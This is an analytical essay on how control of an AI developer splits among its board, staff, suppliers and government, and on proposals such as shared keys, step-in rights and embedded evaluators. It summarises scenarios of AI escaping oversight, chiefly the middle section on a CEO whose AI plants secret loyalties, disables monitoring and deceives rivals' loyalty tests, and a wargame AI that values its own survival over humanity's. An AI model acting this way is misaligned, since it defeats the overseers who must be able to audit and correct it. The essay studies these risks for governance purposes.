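In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure power in committees and legislatures. The method also works for other contests in which some groups can get their way and others can't. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, at some point one party's arrival turns a coalition that would fail into one that can succeed. That party is called pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal. With *n* parties there are *n*! orderings (six for three parties, 24 for four), and the parties' shares add up to one.

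Suppose a developer can keep running and improving its model only if its leadership, its staff and its sole compute supplier all cooperate. The party that joins last is pivotal. Each party joins last in two of the six possible orderings, so each has a share of 1/3.

If a second supplier can replace the first, a supplier is pivotal only when it comes after the leadership and the staff but before the other supplier. That happens in two of the 24 orderings, which gives each supplier 1/12. The leadership and the staff are each pivotal in ten of the other 20, which gives them 5/12 each. Competition cuts the suppliers' combined share from 1/3 to 1/6, but they could regain the lost power by agreeing to act only together.

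If AI then replaces the staff, the leadership needs only one of the two suppliers. A supplier is pivotal when it comes second and the leadership came first, which happens in one of the six orderings. The leadership is pivotal in the other four, so its share is 2/3 and each supplier's is 1/6. The leadership gains most from automation, but each supplier's share also doubles.

The shares change again if the parties care only about running the existing model. Suppose one supplier, the host, holds a copy that it may run alone, while the leadership could run its own copy with either supplier. The six orderings are:

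| Order of arrival | Pivotal party |
|---|---|
| Leadership, host, other supplier | Host |
| Leadership, other supplier, host | Other supplier |
| Host, leadership, other supplier | Host |
| Host, other supplier, leadership | Host |
| Other supplier, leadership, host | Leadership |
| Other supplier, host, leadership | Host |

The host has a 2/3 share of the power, and the leadership and the other supplier have 1/6 each. The leadership also had 2/3 after automation, but it could do nothing until a supplier joined it, whereas the host can run the model alone.

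The game changed partway through OpenAI's 2023 crisis. At first OpenAI needed its board, its staff and Microsoft, so each had about a third of the power. Once Microsoft offered to hire the staff, those two could carry on without the board. The board was then never pivotal, so its share fell to zero and the other two had half each.

The directors still won concessions because the law required their agreement to any settlement. The index does not account for legal rights, how soon a party can act, or how much money it would lose by acting. A supplier that can switch off its machines tonight has the same share as one that will wait 90 days, or one that would lose half its revenue. The index also leaves out force, such as police arresting the engineers or a thief copying the weights.

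A second supplier can replace the first only if it has enough free chips. If each supplier could handle only half the load, the developer would need both, and the leadership, the staff and the two suppliers would each have a quarter of the control.

Even without these complications, the numbers depend on the method. The index treats every ordering as equally likely, though some parties would never work together. Another measure, the Banzhaf index, counts how many winning coalitions would fail if a party left. In the game with staff and two suppliers, it gives each supplier 1/8 instead of 1/12. Both measures help show who can replace whom, but neither can be used to predict who would win a particular dispute.

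### The staff ignore the board

The four breakdowns below all happen to an imaginary developer that keeps its model's weights secret and rents chips from two suppliers. The larger supplier also sells access to a hosted copy of the model.

On the first day, the board dismisses the chief executive. The staff refuse to work for her successor, and the board cannot make them. The suppliers have no reason to take sides as long as someone pays them, so the model keeps running. OpenAI's staff began to revolt within hours of Altman's dismissal, which supports this start to the scenario, but OpenAI still had directors who could negotiate.

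During the first month, the board and the chief executive it dismissed compete for recognition. The board can get a court to confirm its choice of replacement and order the staff to hand over passwords. The dismissed chief executive looks for a company that will hire the whole staff. Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, but a similar offer would probably cost far more now. If no company can afford one, the staff can't easily leave and the board can't replace them, so the standoff could last much longer than the five days it lasted at OpenAI.

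The larger supplier could end it by announcing whose instructions it will follow. A president might also intervene, as Trump did at Nvidia.

A year later, the company probably has a board that the staff accept. If the old directors held out and the staff left, the directors are left with a model that nobody has improved and that free models have probably overtaken.

*Wargames* (Johnson, Saatchi and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 simulations of OpenAI's crisis, with AI agents playing Altman, Murati, Toner and other leading figures. Each agent tried to gain control of OpenAI or to finish in the best possible position. The agents took turns calling one another, forming alliances or making other moves, and another AI system judged who had won. Altman returned to OpenAI in only four of the 20. In one simulation, the judge chose Anthropic's Amodei as the winner because he had used the confusion to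 recruit OpenAI's staff.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that Altman's real return was unlikely, but their simulation can't support this because it covered only the leading figures, and the real outcome depended heavily on more than 700 employees acting together. They also found that informal networks mattered more than formal authority. That fits the real events, but the models may have reproduced accounts of them from their training data. The paper also gets the date of the crisis wrong, placing it in November 2024 in one passage and September 2023 in another.

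### The developer goes bankrupt

On the first day, a lot depends on who gets control of the cash first. If the directors file for Chapter 11 in time, they usually stay in charge and suppliers must stop collecting old debts. If a lender empties the bank account before they file, as happened at Builder.ai, there may be no money for the next day's computing, which can be very expensive. Anthropic, which is nowhere near bankruptcy, expects to pay SpaceX alone about $100 million a day for computing.

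During the first month, the developer needs a new lender, who can demand a quick sale. The larger supplier is well placed to become that lender because the developer owes it rent, it already runs a copy of the model, and it can offer the engineers jobs. If the supplier also has a security interest in the weights, it can usually bid the debt instead of cash at the auction, which may discourage other buyers.

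The judge can refuse to approve the sale, and the US government can block a foreign buyer. The engineers can't legally stop the sale, but they can make the company worth much less by leaving.

A year later, the buyer has the weights and whichever engineers stayed, but may not have kept the old company's safety policy. If the company was reorganised instead of sold, its creditors may have replaced the trust or foundation that used to choose the directors. These steps follow from ordinary bankruptcy law, but no leading developer has gone through them.

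### The leader keeps the best model

In this breakdown, outsiders notice nothing on the first day. The chief executive cancels the release of a new model, citing safety, and gives access only to himself and six colleagues. His explanation is believable because developers sometimes hold back a model for good reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The engineers who manage the accounts could refuse to help him. The board could overrule him if he didn't control it and somebody told it what he was doing.

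The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes how the following months might go. The story is set in 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI systems already do most of its software research. The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a model that never refuses a request, and nobody records his conversations with it.

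He asks this model how to train a secret loyalty into the company's other systems. The model tells him it needs certain databases and chips, and that somebody must switch off part of the monitoring. He already has many of the necessary permissions. To get the rest, he tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating spies. These employees are in the best position to stop him, but they don't know what they are helping him do. Copies of the model then train the next generation to serve him while appearing to follow the company's rules.

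Later that year the president creates an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access and makes company decisions by vote. By then the AI that the committee supervises is loyal to the chief executive. In early 2028 the government uses the Defense Production Act to give rival projects' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals insist on testing OpenBrain's AI for hidden loyalties, but it recognises their tests and deceives them. In the end the chief executive makes the real decisions, although the president keeps his title.

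Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. This scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what its goals are. The group admits that these two assumptions are in tension, since a chief executive who can't check his AI's goals can't be sure that it is loyal to him.

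The story also requires one company to have a commanding lead. OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead, but AI does its research, so that lead represents far more progress than it would now.

Without such a lead, the leader's advantage could disappear before the year is over, because rivals would release something as good. There is no recorded case of a leader secretly keeping a model for private gain. The nearest evidence is the attack that OpenAI's unreleased model carried out in July 2026, without OpenAI having planned it.

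### The state takes over and the staff leave

Suppose Congress has passed a law allowing the president to take over a failing developer. The owners can ask a court to stop the takeover. On the first day, new managers arrive with authority over every account, and a third of the researchers resign. The remaining engineers may obey orders without wanting to build the next model. Anthropic's compliance with the order on Fable 5 shows that a company will switch off a model when it faces penalties, but not that researchers would do their best work for a government they distrusted.

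During the first month, the government can keep the service running if enough engineers stay, and it can order suppliers to keep providing compute. It has replaced the leadership but still needs the staff, and other companies will be making them offers. It can raise pay, bring in contractors or ask another developer for help. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude even though it had other suppliers, so rebuilding a research team could easily take longer.

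By the end of the year, the government has either persuaded enough researchers to return or given the work to another company. If it has done neither, its model is badly out of date.

Participants in a forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought a takeover like this was unlikely. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours considering who would build the first AI system able to make AI research ten times faster. They assumed it would appear in the United States by 2035. In the study, a government-led project meant one in which the government would decide when training started and stopped and would acquire the finished model.

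On average, participants put the chance of such a project at 34 percent. They gave 14 percent to a group of laboratories under government leadership and 9 percent to a single contractor. A government laboratory and nationalising a company partway through got 4 percent each, and legal compulsion got 3 percent. Participants thought the government would prefer less coercive methods that let it draw on private-sector talent.

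These estimates are very uncertain. The average 90 percent range for a government-led project ran from 11 to 61 percent, and discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The workshop also didn't cover what would happen if a developer could already no longer run itself, which might make a government more willing to take it over.

A developer might even ask the government to step in. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which players advised the president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American developer claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

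The players had to judge whether the company's claim was true and how long its lead would last. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act quickly, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China. If a developer's governance broke down, officials would face the same questions with less help, because rival factions might make conflicting claims about what the model could do.

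### What other exercises add

The OpenBrain story borrows its pace of progress from *AI 2027*, a scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI, and the chief executive is only one of several people on the committee in charge.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes role-playing a version of this scenario. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included a US president, the president's chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

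Other runs of the exercise ended very differently. In one, a US government that took the danger seriously led an international pause, and the human players won easily. In another, China took that role, the American players did not cooperate, and the AI won easily. That game also included a power struggle inside an American developer, which made it important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it deals with a user. A faction that controls the system prompt can change what the model does without retraining it.

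Games about competition between countries and companies also suggest that governments would start at a disadvantage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act for states and AI developers. It concludes that very few parties can steer AI, partly because the leading models need so much compute. It also argues that governments and the public will keep reacting to the previous generation of AI unless they control the pace of progress or prepare for new developments. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios, also warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners.

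Players in RAND's games worried about the same imbalance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social effects covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, usually lasting two hours with 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. The players repeatedly warned that a few companies might resist oversight and gain influence over politics. The report recommends that governments plan in advance how to deal with dominant AI companies, from sharing information to intervening in an emergency. The series' report on loss of control covers 26 games and five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and energy crises in Europe and Korea.

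Exercises are good for finding moves that planners have overlooked, but they can't show how often those moves would work, because the designers decide how fast AI improves and the players don't risk losing their jobs or going to prison. Most of these exercises also concern a race between countries or a crisis for the whole economy, so a developer's board, creditors and landlords play little part in them.

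The developers also run their own exercises. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026), which relies on reporting by Axios, describes private planning at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies for an AI attack on banks, communications, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said the company did not consider them inevitable. Part of the planning reportedly covers how to educate Congress after a disaster, when lawmakers might try to slow or shut down AI development. This assumes that the company still has leaders who can speak for it.

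## Arrangements that divide control in advance

Several researchers have proposed arrangements that would give outsiders information, keys or powers before anything goes wrong, rather than relying on the developer's leaders. Each works only if somebody can enforce it once those leaders are gone or have abandoned the developer's purpose.

### Levers outside the company

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and three co-authors, October 2026) starts from the fact that no organisation controls the whole chain from chips to customers. It proposes that several partly independent centres each use their own means of control and monitor one another. For example, a hospital can refuse to buy a model, a pension fund can vote its shares, and a legislature can attach conditions to a military budget.

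The paper proposes that developers publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer includes a name, a date and a number that somebody else could measure. It also describes a way to stop the model that somebody has used or tested, or states that nobody has done so.

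Developers would publish a governance map listing who can stop what, who can override them, and who must hear about an override. Before acting on an important decision, they would also record in a decision register who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would read a summary. Buyers would ask every supplier the three questions before signing a contract, and investors would publish which developers had answered.

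After a breakdown, the developer might have nobody keeping these documents up to date, but a court's custodian could still use the map to find out who can halt a training run. A hostile faction could also use it to find out whom to win over or dismiss, and Rosenbacke acknowledges that it shows "where to apply pressure". Buyers and investors would keep their leverage whatever happened to the board, but they can only withhold money.

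Under one smaller proposal, every AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it. If the developer's managers walked out, its agents would stop one by one without anyone having to act. But an agent guarding the network against intruders would stop too, and a faction that controlled the renewals could keep its own agents running.

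Publication is the first step. The second is a contract that places a supervisor inside each developer. The supervisor is paid from a pooled fund and can block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run. Rosenbacke concedes that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer facing a stop can withdraw or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke therefore wants cloud providers, insurers and investors to make supervision a condition of doing business. A cloud provider could then enforce a stop by switching off machines, if it was willing to lose the rent. The third step is legislation.

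Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted. They admit that the theories they draw on do not establish that it would work.

### Sharing models, auditing them and buying from several suppliers

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. If a chief executive planned a cyberattack using a private model, a government agency might then have an equally good model to counter it.

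Whether this protection survives a governance failure depends on what the developer shared. Whoever captures the company can close any accounts it gave out the same day, but a copy of the weights held by another organisation will keep working. However, nobody can recall that copy if it leaks.

The second remedy is an audit for secret loyalties, which examines the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Auditors could search the data for examples that reward favouring one person, or test how the model responds to requests that seem to come from the chief executive. They depend on the developer for the data and code. Their findings apply only to the version they examined, so a captured company could retrain its model after the audit while customers still trusted the old result.

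Governments can also protect themselves by buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. This remedy holds up best when a developer fails, because the buyer enforces it and is still functioning. However, models from different suppliers could share a flaw if they have the same base model, training data or cloud provider. Switching suppliers also takes time, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

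*AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that a powerful leader attempting a coup could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. But it argues that a leader acting alone cannot remove government oversight, and that some people will consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity.

### Keys that no one person holds

The same report recommends security that works even against a developer's senior executives. A developer could achieve part of this by encrypting its stored weights and dividing the key among several people. Rosenbacke cites a similar American rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two officers to turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both.

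Software allows other combinations, such as any three people out of five. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A program picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first person gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two can draw the line through their points and read off the key at *x* = 0. One person can't, because lines through a single point can have any height at *x* = 0. If the rule requires three people, the program uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use very large whole numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a fixed prime, so that one person's number gives no clue to the key.

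Nobody has to enforce this arrangement, since the encrypted weights are unreadable until enough key-holders cooperate. But it protects only stored copies. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an engineer who controls that computer may be able to copy them. The scheme doesn't cover copies that cloud providers or governments already have, and a captured developer could train a new model without encrypting it this way.

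The key-holders would also gain power. If two rival boards demanded the weights, the key-holders would decide which one got them, unless their instructions required them to wait for a court. If too many key-holders died or lost their shares of the key, the company could lose its backup.

### Rights to step in

A step-in right lets an outsider take over a failing company's contracts or operations. Lenders to toll roads and power stations often negotiate one so they can keep the project running if its owner defaults. Some software customers have a related protection, under which a neutral agent keeps a copy of the source code and releases it to them if the supplier goes out of business.

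An AI developer could make a similar agreement with its compute suppliers and an independent trustee. If the board had no quorum for seven days, for example, the suppliers would take instructions from the trustee, who could keep the current model running but not release a new one. The suppliers could carry this out themselves because they operate the machines, and they would have good reason to comply because the agreement would specify whose orders to follow.

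The trigger is the hardest part to write, because it must cover a faction that misuses the company while still holding valid board meetings, without letting the trustee or an ally take over a healthy developer by declaring a false emergency. Bankruptcy is a poor trigger, because American law generally overrides clauses that take effect when a company goes bankrupt. The trustee would also need staff and money for computing, though far less of both if research stopped.

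A developer would find it harder to resist a regulator with a statutory right to step in. When an American bank fails, the authorities close it and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes over. Insured depositors can usually reach their money by the next working day, often because another bank has bought the business. A regulator could try to sell a failed AI developer in the same way, but the buyers with enough skilled staff would mostly be rival developers, so the sale would leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI.

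### Rules for models used only inside the company

Rules that apply when a company releases a model would not cover a leader who keeps the best one for himself. Stix and colleagues propose that developers test each model for scheming before their own staff use it, and give a written description of its abilities and safeguards to selected employees and government agencies. Each employee's level of access would depend on what their work required. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor use, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise deployment decisions.

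These rules would make it harder for an executive to get private access without leaving a record. But both bodies are inside the company, so a faction that controlled the developer could replace their members or narrow their duties, and in a deadlock they might have nobody to report to. Stix and colleagues also recommend that developers and governments draw up emergency plans together, which would at least give an official a reason to ask questions if the reports stopped.

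Some existing laws might already apply to internal use. The researchers examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that the word "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. They offer this as a possible interpretation, and a court might not accept it.

### Supervision modelled on banking

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He proposes an early-warning system that covers models developers use internally. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group with a prepared response, such as cutting a model off from the network. It could also compare reports and notice that the same attack worked on two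 companies' models, which neither company could see alone.

The second part of the system decides how strict a model's safeguards should be. Mehta measures how much harm a misaligned model could do with the formula

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". *C* is the effective compute used to train the model. *A* measures the model's autonomy, and *R* measures its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. Both *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1, relative to the highest level in the industry. A model with a high score would face tighter network isolation, slower deployment and more independent audits.

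The formula could miss the leader with a secret model. Suppose a widely used model scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, so its ECAR is 0.4*C*. If only seven people can use the same model, an assessor might put its reach at 0.01, which cuts its ECAR fiftyfold, to 0.008*C*. Yet those seven people might be the greater danger. Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models, because a company can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems. The minimum would have to be fairly high to catch this case.

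A second measure counts the hours that testers have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta provisionally counts an hour with full access to the model's internals as 1 and an hour through the ordinary public service as 0.2. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Developers would also prepare emergency shutdown plans, like the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could be wound down. Writing such a plan would show in advance which customers and systems depend on the model. The plan may be the most useful part of the arrangement if governance breaks down, because a custodian could follow it without the people who wrote it.

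The rest depends on a cooperative developer. The two US agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators cannot currently compel companies to report incidents, and he leaves the problem of companies that refuse to comply to later work. A central bank can lend to a bank whose safeguards have failed, but he points out that no equivalent rescue exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread. A supervisor must also be willing to act. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

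A government could abuse the system too. Mehta warns that a coordinator might demand hidden access to models or punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. He proposes legal limits on how officials use the reports, a right of appeal to a court, and automatic expiry unless the legislature renews the scheme.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers, instead of relying on a single regulator. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. The rules would apply to the whole company instead of individual models, so they could also cover internal systems. But the private body's main sanction would be to withdraw the certificate. That would worry a company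 that expects to be sued and can pay damages, but would matter much less to a bankrupt developer or a faction that expected to escape the courts.

### What developers had done by December 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. On 29 September several leading AI companies signed the White House accord, agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to the Associated Press, the accord also provides for internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a board committee would be of little use if the board itself had failed.

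Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the partnership still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

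The arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that helped examine the Hugging Face attack, is stronger. By 15 October six of its employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require limited redactions. METR may criticise these publicly but may not reveal the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

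The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

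METR has disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a staff survey was too small and too vaguely worded to provide much evidence.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and promised details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, but in either case employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

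None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a model. If a faction captured Anthropic, it would inherit the right to redact METR's reports and could probably end the arrangement. METR could then announce that it had lost access, which would at least warn customers, suppliers and officials. In a deadlock, METR's six employees might be among the few outsiders who could tell a court what Anthropic's systems were doing.

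A legal duty is harder to escape than a voluntary agreement. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and a state can enforce its law against a developer that never agreed to it. But an audit usually reports on what has already happened, and a fine has little effect on a company with no money.

Anthropic has shown how easily a functioning company can withdraw a promise. In its 2023 safety policy, it committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's reasoning has some force, because a careful developer that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Mehta thinks this makes formal shutdown plans more necessary.

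In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a third-level model without the promised detailed definition. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. A faction in control of the company could change a voluntary policy just as easily, and with worse motives.

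### The cost of dividing control

The main objection to dividing control is that a company may need to act within minutes. Suppose five people hold keys to a model, each has an 80 percent chance of responding to an emergency within an hour, and each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to misuse a key. If they act independently, the rule for how many must agree has these effects:

| Keys needed | Chance that enough people respond | Chance that enough people would misuse their keys |
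|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern shows why one rule should not cover every action. Copying the weights or removing a model's safeguards is rarely urgent and may be impossible to undo, so it makes sense to require three or four keys. Stopping a model is urgent and usually reversible, so one key should be enough. But a one-key rule would let any holder cut off hospitals and banks for no good reason. Rosenbacke suggests limiting this damage with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

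The table also assumes that the key-holders' choices are independent. Five directors of the same company might resign together or all believe the same false story. Choosing key-holders from different organisations and countries would reduce this risk, but they could be slower to reach and less able to judge a technical emergency.

Dividing control can also spread dangerous capabilities, because every outside party with access, including evaluators, gives thieves another target. In August 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its digital keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Supervised access on the developer's machines is the safest way to share, but it is also the easiest for a captured developer to cut off. Sharing copies of the weights protects better against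 capture but makes theft easier, so the choice depends on which danger seems greater.

The last drawback is confusion about who must act. Five people who can each stop a model may all wait for somebody else, especially if whoever acts must answer for the lost revenue. Rosenbacke would make one named person responsible for each decision and let others challenge it, but recognises that too much personal blame pushes people towards the decision that is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke would therefore judge the named person on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, even if the decision turned out badly.
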